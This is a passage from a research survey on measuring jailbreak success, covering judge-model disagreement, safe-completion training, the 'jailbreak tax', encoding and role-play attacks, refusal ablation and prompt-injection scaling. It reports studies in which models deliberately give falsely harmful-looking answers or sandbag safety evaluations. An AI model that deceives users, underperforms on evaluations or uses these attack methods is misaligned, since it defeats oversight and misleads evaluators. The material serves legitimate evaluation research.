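The line between refusal and evasion can also be unclear. For example, a model asked how to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it. Counting such replies as evasions rather than refusals added 8.9 points to the share of Qwen responses that Claude Opus 5 labelled as non-refusals. This and two other labelling changes raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate stayed at about 22%. A study that infers willingness from the non-refusal rate could therefore report a large change caused only by the labelling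 rules.

Garbled text causes a similar disagreement. Among the 100 Qwen responses to encoded requests, each of the eight judges counted between 0 and 8 cases of compliance, but between 49 and 100 non-refusals. They broadly agreed that the attacker got little, but disagreed about whether the model had refused. Bin Safi attributes this disagreement to the lack of a class for requests that the model decoded wrongly.

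### Changing the judging model

Small judges also miss most successes when human labels are available for comparison. Huang and colleagues ran JailMeter, their system for extracting and grading the relevant parts of a response, with four different language models doing the judging. The 330 test responses included 73 successes according to the human labels, so the true rate was 22.1%. The last two columns below follow from the precision and recall that they report:

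| Judging model | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.3% | 94.5% | 1.9% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 75.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 86.3% | 7.4% | 24.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B identified only 5 of the 73 successes, so it would understate the success rate almost fifteenfold. Its accuracy is 79%, barely above the 78% that a judge would get by always answering "failed". Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o have nearly equal accuracy but err in opposite directions, much like the judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, so their measured success rates differ by six percentage points on identical responses.

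A more capable model can be a worse judge. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini, and when Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to apply the StrongREJECT rubric, it found none of the real successes. They suggest that more capable models apply a strict rubric more strictly. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses in the test, so its advantage might not hold for other models' responses.

Training can overcome much of the weakness of small judges. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,500 examples of JailMeter's judgments, the model found 90.4% of the successes and reached an accuracy of 95.2%. Bin Safi likewise limits her conclusion to general-purpose models that must answer with a single word, and excludes judges trained for the task.

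### Safe answers that look like incapacity

Even a judge that reads every response correctly may give the wrong impression of the target model, because safety training doesn't always teach a model to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training OpenAI switched to with GPT-5, which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. The model learns to choose between answering fully, giving only general guidance that nobody could directly act on, and declining while suggesting something safer.

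The training computes a reward by multiplying a helpfulness score *h* by a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1:

reward = *h* × *s*

If a request is risky to answer in detail, a full answer might get *h* = 1 but *s* = 0, for a reward of 0 (all scores here are made up). A curt refusal might get 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining why the model won't go further, so a thoughtful refusal can also earn a good reward.

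Yuan and colleagues illustrate the change with a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. The older model o3, which had learned only to comply or refuse, answered in full when the question read like a neutral exercise but flatly refused almost the same question when it was worded more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the neutral version, pointed to professional standards and offered safer kinds of help.

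They also compared two models with the same architecture that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training was safer on requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly malicious ones. Because the models were otherwise trained the same way, a less detailed answer from the model with the new training is more likely to reflect restraint than ignorance.

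An ordinary jailbreak test usually has no such twin to compare with. A general overview may come from a model that could give the details but withholds them, or from one that can't give any more detail. Refusal matching counts both responses as successful attacks, and a usefulness score gives both the same low mark. The three-stage formula also handles these cases poorly because it treats refusal as all or nothing, while the first model has answered part of the request and declined the rest.

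*DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read both images and text, counts safe completions as a separate outcome. The GPT-5 family had the highest safe-completion rate, averaging 7.9%, and its smallest member, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9%. GPT-5-Nano was also the least stable when testers altered the inputs slightly. This rate alone can't show how much of a small model's caution comes from training and how much from knowing less.

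Some safety methods produce responses that look even more like incapacity. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training that uses *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the version that keeps updating the probes, three other kinds of response replaced harmful answers. Some steered the request towards something harmless without declining it. Others appeared to comply but contained no usable instructions. Many, especially from a Mistral model, were disrupted text. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected versions of the models.

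These models produce nonsense because of their safety training, so a tester who took it as a sign of incapacity would badly misread them. The earlier advice to label such answers by their content, without assuming a cause, matters most here.

### Deliberately wrong answers

A model can also protect against misuse by answering falsely. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2026) studies responses that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors that make them harmless. In one experiment, the researchers told more than 80 models that a harmful request forced them to give up honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness. Each model had to reason about its options first, then write a fake answer, refuse or comply.

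Many leading models preferred to give up honesty, but this preference varied unpredictably from model to model. Grok-3 rarely chose to lie, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. Because the prompt spelled out the option of lying, the results show what models prefer when offered that option, not how often they lie in ordinary jailbreak tests.

A second experiment tests judge errors more directly. The researchers asked models to write answers that looked harmful but were intentionally flawed, removed any refusals, and gave the rest to eight jailbreak judges, including HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric. If the fakes were as harmless as intended, α was zero and every reported success was a false positive. Reported success rose with the general ability of the model that wrote the fakes. For this kind of response, then, the judges' FPR rose with the target's capability, which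 makes *stronger* models look more vulnerable.

More capable models were better at writing convincing fakes but not clearly more inclined to choose them. Across 41 models, the correlation between capability and the preference for lying was 0.21, which could easily be chance. A comparison between a weak and a strong model could therefore go wrong because some judges may pass the weak model's nonsense and others the strong model's fluent falsehoods.

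In one sense these answers work as a defense, since an attacker who follows them gains nothing. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes them as a possible honeypot, a decoy that wastes an attacker's effort. They can also mislead automated attacks that search for prompts a judge will count as successful jailbreaks. But a developer who relies on them has a model that deceives users, and can't easily tell from benchmark scores whether the model is giving decoy answers or its safeguards have failed.

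### Telling a deliberate failure from a real one

A transcript can show whether a failure was deliberate only if deliberate failures tend to read differently from real ones. A cautious expert and a poorly informed model answering as well as it can are both likely to produce a vague overview or a recipe with a wrong quantity, so reading the transcript more carefully doesn't help much in such cases.

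Some transcripts give better evidence of whether the model understood the request. Bin Safi asked her annotators to separate *sidestepped* answers, where the model understood the request and answered something else, from *nonsense*, which included sincere answers to a misread request. If the model writes out a wrongly decoded request and then answers it, it probably misread the original. If it carefully explains how to prevent the crime in the request, it probably understood. Gemini's evasion label covered avoidance, success and apparent incapacity. Of the 39 Qwen responses in the annotators' sample that Gemini had labelled evasion, the main annotator judged that 16 sidestepped the request, 13 gave the requested help, 7 were nonsense and 3 gave partial but unusable answers.

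The most direct further evidence is the model's performance on a harmless task that needs the same skill. If the model reliably solves the harmless version but fails the harmful one, lack of skill is a poor explanation. The dishonesty study built such pairs from maths problems, whose answers anyone can check. A gap between the two versions still doesn't prove that the model failed on purpose, since the harmful wording might confuse or distract it.

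A model's written reasoning can give judges some of the information they lack. In the dishonesty study, language models that read this reasoning detected fakes about as well as the researchers' internal probes, because the target often wrote down its plan to deceive. This works only if the tester can see the reasoning and the model writes its real plan there.

The probes work without a written plan. The researchers trained them on activations from a model instructed to be honest or dishonest about the same facts. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that, on three models with about 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fake harmful answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary instructions. Those two sets differ in topic as well as honesty, so a probe that only reacted to harmful subjects might also separate them.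 The maths problems are a fairer test, because the researchers could compare correct answers with new errors under the same harmful theme. Probes for larger models did reasonably well on this test, but those for small models failed, which is a serious limitation because failures are most often ambiguous in small models.

Neither comparison fully shows whether a probe can tell a deliberate error from an honest one. For that, a tester would also need the probe's readings on problems the model tries to solve and gets wrong. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outside testers of closed models usually lack, so these testers have to rely mostly on the model's behaviour, and therefore on harmless versions of the task.

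Even those results assume that the model is trying. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that test designers must allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically. A model that recognises a test could deliberately fail the harmless version too, and would then look incapable on both. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Llama-3.3-70B deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations, and the researchers check whether its activations reveal this.

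## Control experiments that hold willingness fixed

When a safety-trained model gives a poor answer under a jailbreak, the cause may be unwillingness, inability or both. Souly and colleagues faced this problem when they suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They couldn't test this by sending jailbroken harmful requests to ordinary models, because answer quality would depend on both willingness and capability, and a tester has to hold one constant to learn about the other.

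In the three-stage formula, the rate of useful success is *u*(1 − *r*)*c*. If the tester can make *r* zero, the rate is *uc*, the share of requests that the model can both understand and carry out under the attack. The drop from the model's rate without the attack then shows how much capability the model loses under the attack. A tester can bring *r* close to zero by using a model that doesn't refuse, or by asking questions that no model has reason to refuse. The tester can also make a model refuse harmless questions, jailbreak it, and look only at the questions it answers.

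### Harmful requests to an unaligned model

An *unaligned model* answers harmful requests willingly, either because it never had safety training or because somebody removed it. Souly and colleagues again used Dolphin, an unaligned version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B. They applied 37 jailbreaks to the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and scored Dolphin's answers with their rubric. If Dolphin is equally willing under every jailbreak, differences between its scores must come from the jailbreaks' effects on its understanding or skill.

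Souly and colleagues then compared Dolphin's average score under each jailbreak with how often the same jailbreak avoided refusal by three safety-trained models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B). The jailbreaks that the safety-trained models refused least often tended to draw the worst answers from Dolphin. They present this as a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient.

In an earlier version of the experiment, with 27 jailbreaks, Souly and colleagues found that adding a jailbreak almost always made Dolphin's answers worse. Its scores were close to zero when the request was in Zulu or in a code. Given one common encoding, Dolphin often failed to understand the request and "decoded" it as a stock sentence about a fox and a dog, whatever the original text had been. But Dolphin also did somewhat worse when the attack asked for a poem first, or for an answer in the style of an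 encyclopedia article. It clearly understood those requests, so these attacks lowered *c* and left *u* roughly unchanged.

The negative relation in the scatter plot could arise without any change in willingness, because Souly and colleagues measured non-refusal by refusal matching, which counts nonsense as willingness. Suppose the safety-trained models refuse 80% of the requests they understand. If they understand everything, 20% of their responses contain no refusal. With a code that cuts *u* to 0.2 and leaves *r* unchanged, they refuse only 16% of requests, so non-refusals rise to 84%. If the code affects Dolphin in the same way, Dolphin's score falls by four fifths, and the plot slopes downwards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that jailbreaks reduce capability, but weaker evidence that the ones best at overcoming *unwillingness* reduce it most.

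Dolphin's willingness may not be constant either. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that Dolphin variants complied with 75% to 95% of a sample of 20 harmful prompts. If a jailbreak removes the remaining refusals, the extra answers hide part of the loss in skill. Counting Dolphin's explicit refusals under each attack would show whether this happens.

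The larger problem is that Dolphin is a different model from those being tested, so a code that Dolphin can't read may be no obstacle to GPT-4o. A closer control is the same model with its safety training removed. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) made such controls for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, but did not apply jailbreaks to either version. One of their methods trains the model further on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another, *refusal ablation*, finds an internal direction associated with refusing and removes it from the model's weights.

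Neither retraining nor refusal ablation changed accuracy much on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous biology, chemistry and cyber attacks. Compliance with harmful requests about biology rose from below 5% in most of the original Llama models to as much as 95%. On open-ended trivia questions, however, the retrained models' answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals', while refusal ablation left ratings about the same. Even a matched unaligned model can therefore be somewhat weaker than the original, and the multiple-choice scores did not show this difference.

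Dombrowski and colleagues also measure knowledge without removing anything, by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer letters and taking the highest. This gives an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. The method works only where testers can see the probabilities and a single letter is a sufficient answer.

### Harmless questions to a safety-trained model

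The tester can also change the request instead of the model. Souly and colleagues took 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, rewrote them with jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o has no reason to refuse a question about accounting, lower accuracy should mean lower capability. Again, jailbreaks that drew fewer refusals on harmful requests tended to go with lower MMLU scores. They measured non-refusal the same way as in the Dolphin experiment, so the same doubt applies to the slope of this relation.

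The losses themselves can be large. In the earlier version, GPT-4 answered 78% of 168 MMLU questions correctly without a jailbreak. It fell below 50% on questions translated into Hmong or Zulu, and to 35% on questions in a simple letter-substitution code. Because each question has four options, a model that understood nothing and guessed would still get 25%. Suppose GPT-4 knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest:

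accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

An accuracy of 78% then corresponds to a *k* of about 71%, and an accuracy of 35% to a *k* of about 13%. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 55%, but the share of questions that GPT-4 could answer without guessing fell by 81%. Multiple-choice tests understate the damage from severe attacks unless the tester corrects for guessing.

Those accuracies also leave out responses with no valid answer. When GPT-4 got no instructions on how to mark its choice, more than 60% of its responses to one attack were impossible to grade. With instructions, the share was below 10% for every attack but one. In one remaining failure, GPT-4 decoded a physics question, stated the correct answer, and then encoded a letter that was not among the options. When an attack requires coded output, a model can find the correct answer but fail to encode it, and accuracy over valid answers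 doesn't count that failure.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* applies the same control on a larger scale, with 28 jailbreaks, five biology benchmarks and five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks come from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers format each question with one of ten prompting strategies, such as decoding the text before answering, and then apply the jailbreak. They keep the accuracy of the best strategy for each jailbreak, and for the baseline without one, because a real attacker would also look for the wording that works best. No strategy was best more than 20.2% of the time, so testing with one fixed strategy would often have made poor prompting look like a loss of capability.

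The study's decoding audit helps to separate *u* from *c*, which accuracy alone can't do. The two-turn strategies complicate this because they present the coded question first and then the answer options in plain text. A model that failed to decode the question could still rule out implausible options, so its accuracy could be above chance even with *u* at zero.

Models are not always willing to answer harmless questions. Claude v1.3, for example, refused one in a role-play frame. A tester who scored that refusal as a wrong answer would mistake caution for incapacity, so testers using this control also need to count refusals.

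A more serious objection is that answering a multiple-choice question is not much like carrying out a harmful project. A working procedure needs many correct steps, and small losses multiply. If an attack lowers accuracy on each step from 95% to 90%, the loss on a single question is about 5%. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting everything right falls from 60% to 35%, a loss of about 42%. The Claude data provide some evidence of such an effect. Averaged over all models, jailbroken models lost 12.0% of their accuracy on the benchmark that depends most on recall and 21.8% on the one that needs the most reasoning. In a preliminary trial with an agent on open-ended biology tasks, which used a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, the average loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the question benchmarks. The researchers also say they assume that losses on harmless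 biology carry over to the harmful requests the jailbreaks were made for.

### Harmless questions that a model refuses

The controls so far take away the refusal that a jailbreak exists to overcome. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, put it back, but on questions with known answers. They used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K, and harder problems from maths competitions. They then made models refuse these questions in three ways:

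- **An instruction.** A system prompt, which the attacker can't alter, tells the model not to answer questions on the topic. On the school problems, Llama 3.1 70B then refused 99.6% of the time, but the 8B model only 69.5%.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on about 9,000 to 10,000 questions on the topic, each paired with a refusal. Both the 8B and the 70B model then refused about 95% of the school problems.
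- **Rewording.** Another language model rewrites the problems so that a sum about apples becomes a sum about bombs, with the same numbers and the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with no extra training, refused 92.8% of the resulting set, EvilMath.

Rewording has the advantage of using the model's real safety training, but it could also make a problem harder or spoil its logic. To check for this, Nikolić and colleagues made a second set, UnicornMath, by rewording the problems with odd but harmless things such as unicorns and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model solved its UnicornMath partner. Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.1% on the original school problems but only 52.0% on UnicornMath. The two sets may not contain the same problems, but the size of the gap suggests that strange wording alone can lower scores substantially.

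### Calculating the jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues report two numbers for each attack. The *success rate* is the share of questions that the model answers and doesn't refuse. The *jailbroken utility* is the share of those answers that are correct:

success rate = P(the model answers)

jailbroken utility = P(the answer is correct | the model answers)

The vertical bar means "given that", so questions the model still refuses have no direct effect on the utility. The *baseline utility* is the accuracy of the same model before anyone made it refuse. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of this accuracy that the attack destroys:

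jailbreak tax = (baseline utility − jailbroken utility) / baseline utility

For Llama 3.1 70B on the school problems, the baseline is 93.9%. Here are two imaginary attacks on that model, each with 1,000 problems:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the model answers | 800 | 400 |
| Correct answers | 376 | 376 |
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Jailbroken utility | 47% | 94% |
| Jailbreak tax | 50% | about 0% |

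For attack A, the tax is (93.9 − 47) / 93.9, or 49.9%. Both attacks yield 376 correct answers, so they would get the same usefulness score. Attack A overcomes most refusals but makes the answers less accurate, while attack B overcomes fewer refusals without reducing accuracy. An attacker who can retry refused questions would prefer attack B.

Nikolić and colleagues define success as any response other than a refusal, but elsewhere tie it to an answer in a prescribed format. A garbled response could therefore count as a failed jailbreak, which lowers the success rate, or as a wrong answer, which raises the tax. A replication should count such responses separately.

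### What the attacks cost

On Llama 3.1 70B with the refusal instruction, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the attack. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers, removed 91% of the accuracy on school maths, leaving about eight correct in every 100 answers the model gave. The largest loss in any of the maths experiments was 92%. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR removed more than 80% of the accuracy. TAP, a more elaborate variant of PAIR, and MultiJail, which translates the request, each removed more than 40%.

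Some attacks cost almost nothing. Adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt restored the model's answers with no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning the refusals away preserved most of the accuracy, as did a *many-shot* attack, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions. Yet the many-shot attack got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Across attacks, the success rate was a poor guide to the tax. The tax did not clearly rise with the difficulty of the maths either, which sits awkwardly with the Claude results on reasoning. (Nor did it fall with model size among the Llama models, although it fell with capability among the Claude models.)

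PAIR and TAP each got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer EvilMath questions more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. Refusal matching would have rated the model almost completely broken without detecting that loss.

Some attacks caused little loss of accuracy, which also helps to rule out the possibility that making the model refuse damaged its skill. If it had, no attack could have restored the original accuracy. Nikolić and colleagues also tested models on subjects they had not learned to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before it was trained to refuse maths and 84.6% afterwards.

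PAIR's poor result contrasts with StrongREJECT, where Souly and colleagues count it among their most effective attacks. The different tasks probably explain much of this. A paraphrased open question usually leaves something useful to answer, but changing one number in a maths problem makes it impossible to get right. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and also ran a version of PAIR with instructions to change only the context around the question. When a rewrite loses information, the tax measures damage to the question as well as to the model's performance. The attacker gets a bad answer either way, but if the question was damaged, a more skilled model could not have done better.

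### What induced refusals leave open

The tax compares accuracy on all the questions with accuracy on those the model answers under attack, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Suppose half of 1,000 problems are easy, with a baseline of 100%, and half are hard, with a baseline of 60%. The overall baseline is 80%. An attack that doesn't affect skill gets the model to answer 400 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It gets 460 of the 500 right, or 92%, so the tax is −15%. If it answers 100 easy and 400 hard problems instead, it gets 340 right, or 68%, and the tax is +15%. Computing the baseline on only the questions the model answered under attack removes this error. The error is small for attacks with success rates near 100%.

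Artificial refusals may also be shallower than real ones. A model that obeys a one-line instruction not to discuss biology may stop obeying when a second line contradicts the first, which is how the contrary instruction worked. Ordinary safety training covers many topics and may teach the model to recognise what a request is for. Success rates against artificial refusals are therefore weak evidence of success rates against real refusals. The tax may carry over better, since it is measured only on questions the model answers.

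Even there, a model may answer without using its full ability. If Claude 3.5 Haiku deliberately gave wrong answers to some EvilMath problems, as models did in the study of strategic dishonesty, those errors would count towards the tax even though they came from safety training rather than a loss of skill. Nikolić and colleagues describe an example in which the jailbroken model's reasoning goes wrong partway through, and the error could be accidental or deliberate.

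They suggest that developers give researchers access to unaligned versions of their leading models, so the researchers can measure the tax on truly harmful tasks. This would also deal with the mismatch between Dolphin and the models of interest. The drawback is that developers would have to trust researchers with a model that refuses nothing.

### Measuring understanding, refusal and competence separately

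None of the controls gives *u*, *r* and *c* by itself, but together they can. A tester needs matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests that call for the same skill, and has to put both through the same attack. On the harmless requests, the tester records how often the model can restate what it was asked and how often it does the task well. On the harmful ones, the tester records explicit refusals and useful answers, with everything else in a class of its own. For the weak and strong models of the earlier example, the results would be these:

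| Measurement under the attack | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests restated correctly | 20% | 95% |
| Harmless requests done well | 10% | 85.5% |
| Harmful requests refused | 2% | 66.5% |
| Harmful requests given useful help | 9% | 25.65% |

The first row is *u*. Dividing the second row by the first gives *c*, which is 50% for the weak model and 90% for the strong one. There are two ways to calculate the refusal rate *r*. Dividing refusals by the share of requests understood gives 2/20, or 10%, for the weak model and 66.5/95, or 70%, for the strong one. Dividing useful help by the help the model could have given, then subtracting from 1, gives the same rates (1 − 9/10 and 1 − 25.65/85.5).

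To calculate the tax, testers also need the model's accuracy on the harmless requests *without* the attack. Refusals of harmless requests under the attack would show that the model reacts to the frame and not to the content. The restatement test should be a separate run, because asking a model to write out the request first can improve its answer. Of the ten strategies in the Claude experiments, decoding first won most often. Open-ended tasks avoid the problem of guessing. The StrongREJECT documentation describes a trial version of WMDP that turns the multiple-choice questions into open ones and scores refusal, accuracy and quality.

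The sample also has to be large when the model understands few of the requests. With 100 harmful requests, the weak model would understand 20 and refuse two of them. One more refusal would raise the estimate of *r* from 10% to 15%.

With real data, the two estimates of *r* will often disagree. Suppose the weak model refuses 2% of the harmful requests as before but gives useful help on only 5%. The estimate of *r* from refusals is still 10%, but the estimate from the shortfall in useful help is 50%. The harmful tasks may be harder than their harmless partners, or the model may be deliberately giving poor answers. Testing an unaligned version of the same model on the same requests could help distinguish these explanations. If it gives useful help on about 5% or 6% of them, the tasks are probably harder. If it gives useful help on 10%, the ordinary model was probably giving poor answers deliberately.

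## Attacks that only capable models can follow

Some jailbreaks require a capable target model. If an attacker encodes a request, the model has to decode it before responding, and often has to write its answer in the same code. A request in a rare language requires a model that has learned the language from little text. An attack that fills the prompt with examples requires a model that can process a long input and pick up the pattern in it. Nikolić and colleagues, for instance, used 50, 100 or 200 examples in their many-shot attack.

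In the three-stage formula, these attacks lower understanding (*u*) and sometimes skill (*c*). The attacker hopes the refusal rate (*r*) will fall by more. As models improve, the drops in *u* and *c* shrink, and success then depends on how often the models refuse requests they can now understand.

### Abilities that reach further than safety training

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work on models with safety training. One, which they call *mismatched generalization*, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model can pick up a standard text encoding from the web and learn to follow instructions written in it, even though its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. It may then answer an encoded request that it would have refused in plain English.

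Their other explanation is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack asks the model to open its answer with a cooperative phrase, after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests under this attack, compared with 6% when asked to open with a neutral greeting.

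Mismatched generalization gives a reason to expect new vulnerabilities in more capable models, because their abilities cover more ground. The test with a standard text encoding, described earlier for GPT-3.5 Turbo, supports this. These are the results for all three models when both the request and the answer were in code:

| Target model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
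| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-4 either refused or gave an on-topic harmful answer every time, so it probably understood nearly all the requests. Without an attack, it had refused 94% of them and given harmful answers to 3%. The encoding therefore left its *u* close to 1 and lowered its *r* from about 97% to 66%. All but three of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear, leaving far too few to estimate its *r*.

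The attack's success also depends on which part is encoded. When only the request was encoded, harmful answers fell to 9% for GPT-4 and to none for Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse more easily when its partly written answer is in plain text than when it is encoded.

A harder code can protect a stronger model in the same way. With a letter-substitution code, 62% of GPT-4's responses were unclear, 22% were refusals and 16% were harmful answers. The attack succeeded less than half as often as it did with the standard encoding, but GPT-4 was no more cautious. It refused 7 of the 12 requests it seems to have understood (58%). Wei and colleagues predicted that a later model might follow this code reliably. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) found more generally that as encodings get harder, models refuse less and give more incoherent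 replies, and that attacks succeed most often at intermediate difficulty.

The role-play attacks suggest that GPT-4's safety training was no weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Under three role-play prompts from a public jailbreak site, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 78% to 97% of the requests, and GPT-4 to 50% to 75%. Both models can follow a role-play in plain English, so *u* should matter little here. GPT-4 was more vulnerable only where the attack needed an ability that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked.

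GPT-3.5 Turbo was still unsafe overall despite that inability. When Wei and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of their attacks worked on it, the success rate was 100% for all three models.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that larger models and more data won't fix these failures, because scale doesn't remove the conflict between objectives and adds abilities that safety training may not cover. The paper argues for *safety-capability parity*, meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't flag a harmful request written in a code it can't read.

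### Inverse scaling and injected instructions

The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 involves only two models, which differ in safety training as well as ability. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, produced evidence from many more models, most with no safety training. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. *Inverse scaling* means that models do worse at a task as they get better at predicting text. The contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 arithmetic operations.

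One winning task tests *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in material the model is meant to process. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences, and not to obey any instructions in them. It then gives several worked examples, followed by a sentence that contains a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarfs. The right response is to repeat or capitalise that sentence like the others.

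The smallest models did badly because they couldn't yet copy or capitalise sentences reliably. Performance improved until about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse in every series of models. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models starting to follow the planted command. Models with further training in following instructions were among the worst at large scales, which fits this explanation. The curve for performance is an inverted U, but an attacker's success would follow a different curve, because the smallest models fail at the user's task without obeying the planted command.

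The size of the decline is hard to translate into successful attacks because the task measures *loss* rather than how often models obey. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct continuation. If one model gives it a probability of 5% and a larger one gives it 1%, the loss rises from 3.0 to 4.6, although both models would nearly always get it wrong.

The trend may not continue either. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, but kept falling on four, including prompt injection.

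But a single extra example from the same task was enough to make the prompt injection curve turn upwards for the largest model. Even then, the largest model was at most slightly better than one with a billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do an easier, distracting task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one, but they did not test this explanation.

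If they are right, resistance to an attack can improve with ability alone, because a model first becomes able to follow a planted command and later becomes able to work out that it shouldn't. The single extra example also shows that a test's wording can change the direction of a trend, so a few rising scores are a poor basis for predicting the next one.

### How much ability survives a jailbreak

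*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, measures how ability under attack changes across five Claude models. It uses the five biology benchmarks, 28 jailbreaks and ten prompting strategies described earlier. Nineteen of the jailbreaks use codes, and the rest rely on role-play, planted instructions and similar methods.

The table shows accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the average relative loss over all five benchmarks. Relative loss, like the jailbreak tax, is the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The paper reports the losses for the first and last rows, and the others can be calculated from its accuracy figures.

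| Model | GPQA, no jailbreak | GPQA, average jailbreak | Relative loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 7.7% |

The loss shrinks with every step up in ability. It fell by about a third when Opus 4.6 was allowed to think for as long as it could. The last two rows, which show this drop, come from the same model, so a difference in training can't explain it.

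Guessing makes the two models' losses on GPQA look closer than they are. With the correction for four-option questions described earlier, Haiku 4.5's loss rises from 39.5% to about 64%, while Opus 4.6's loss at maximum thinking rises only from 5.5% to about 8%.

Decoding ability explains much of the trend. The 0.793 correlation between decoding and accuracy comes from transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 could read four codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Stronger models are probably better at both decoding and science, so the two would correlate somewhat even if neither helped the other. But the losses from different kinds of attack also suggest that decoding matters. For role-play and planted instructions, the loss dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%. For complex codes, it shrank more gradually as successive models could read more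 of them.

The best prompting strategy also changed with ability. Just asking for the answer worked best most often for Haiku 4.5, while telling the model to decode the text first worked best most often for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Instructions to work carefully seem to help only models that can carry them out.

The losses tended to be larger on tasks that need more reasoning. The researchers measured that need by comparing accuracy with and without reasoning before the answer, in both cases without a jailbreak. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA. For Sonnet 4.5 and both Opus models, the benchmarks ranked in nearly the same order by this gain as by loss. For Haiku 4.5, the two rankings had little relation, probably because the model often failed at decoding and never reached the reasoning.

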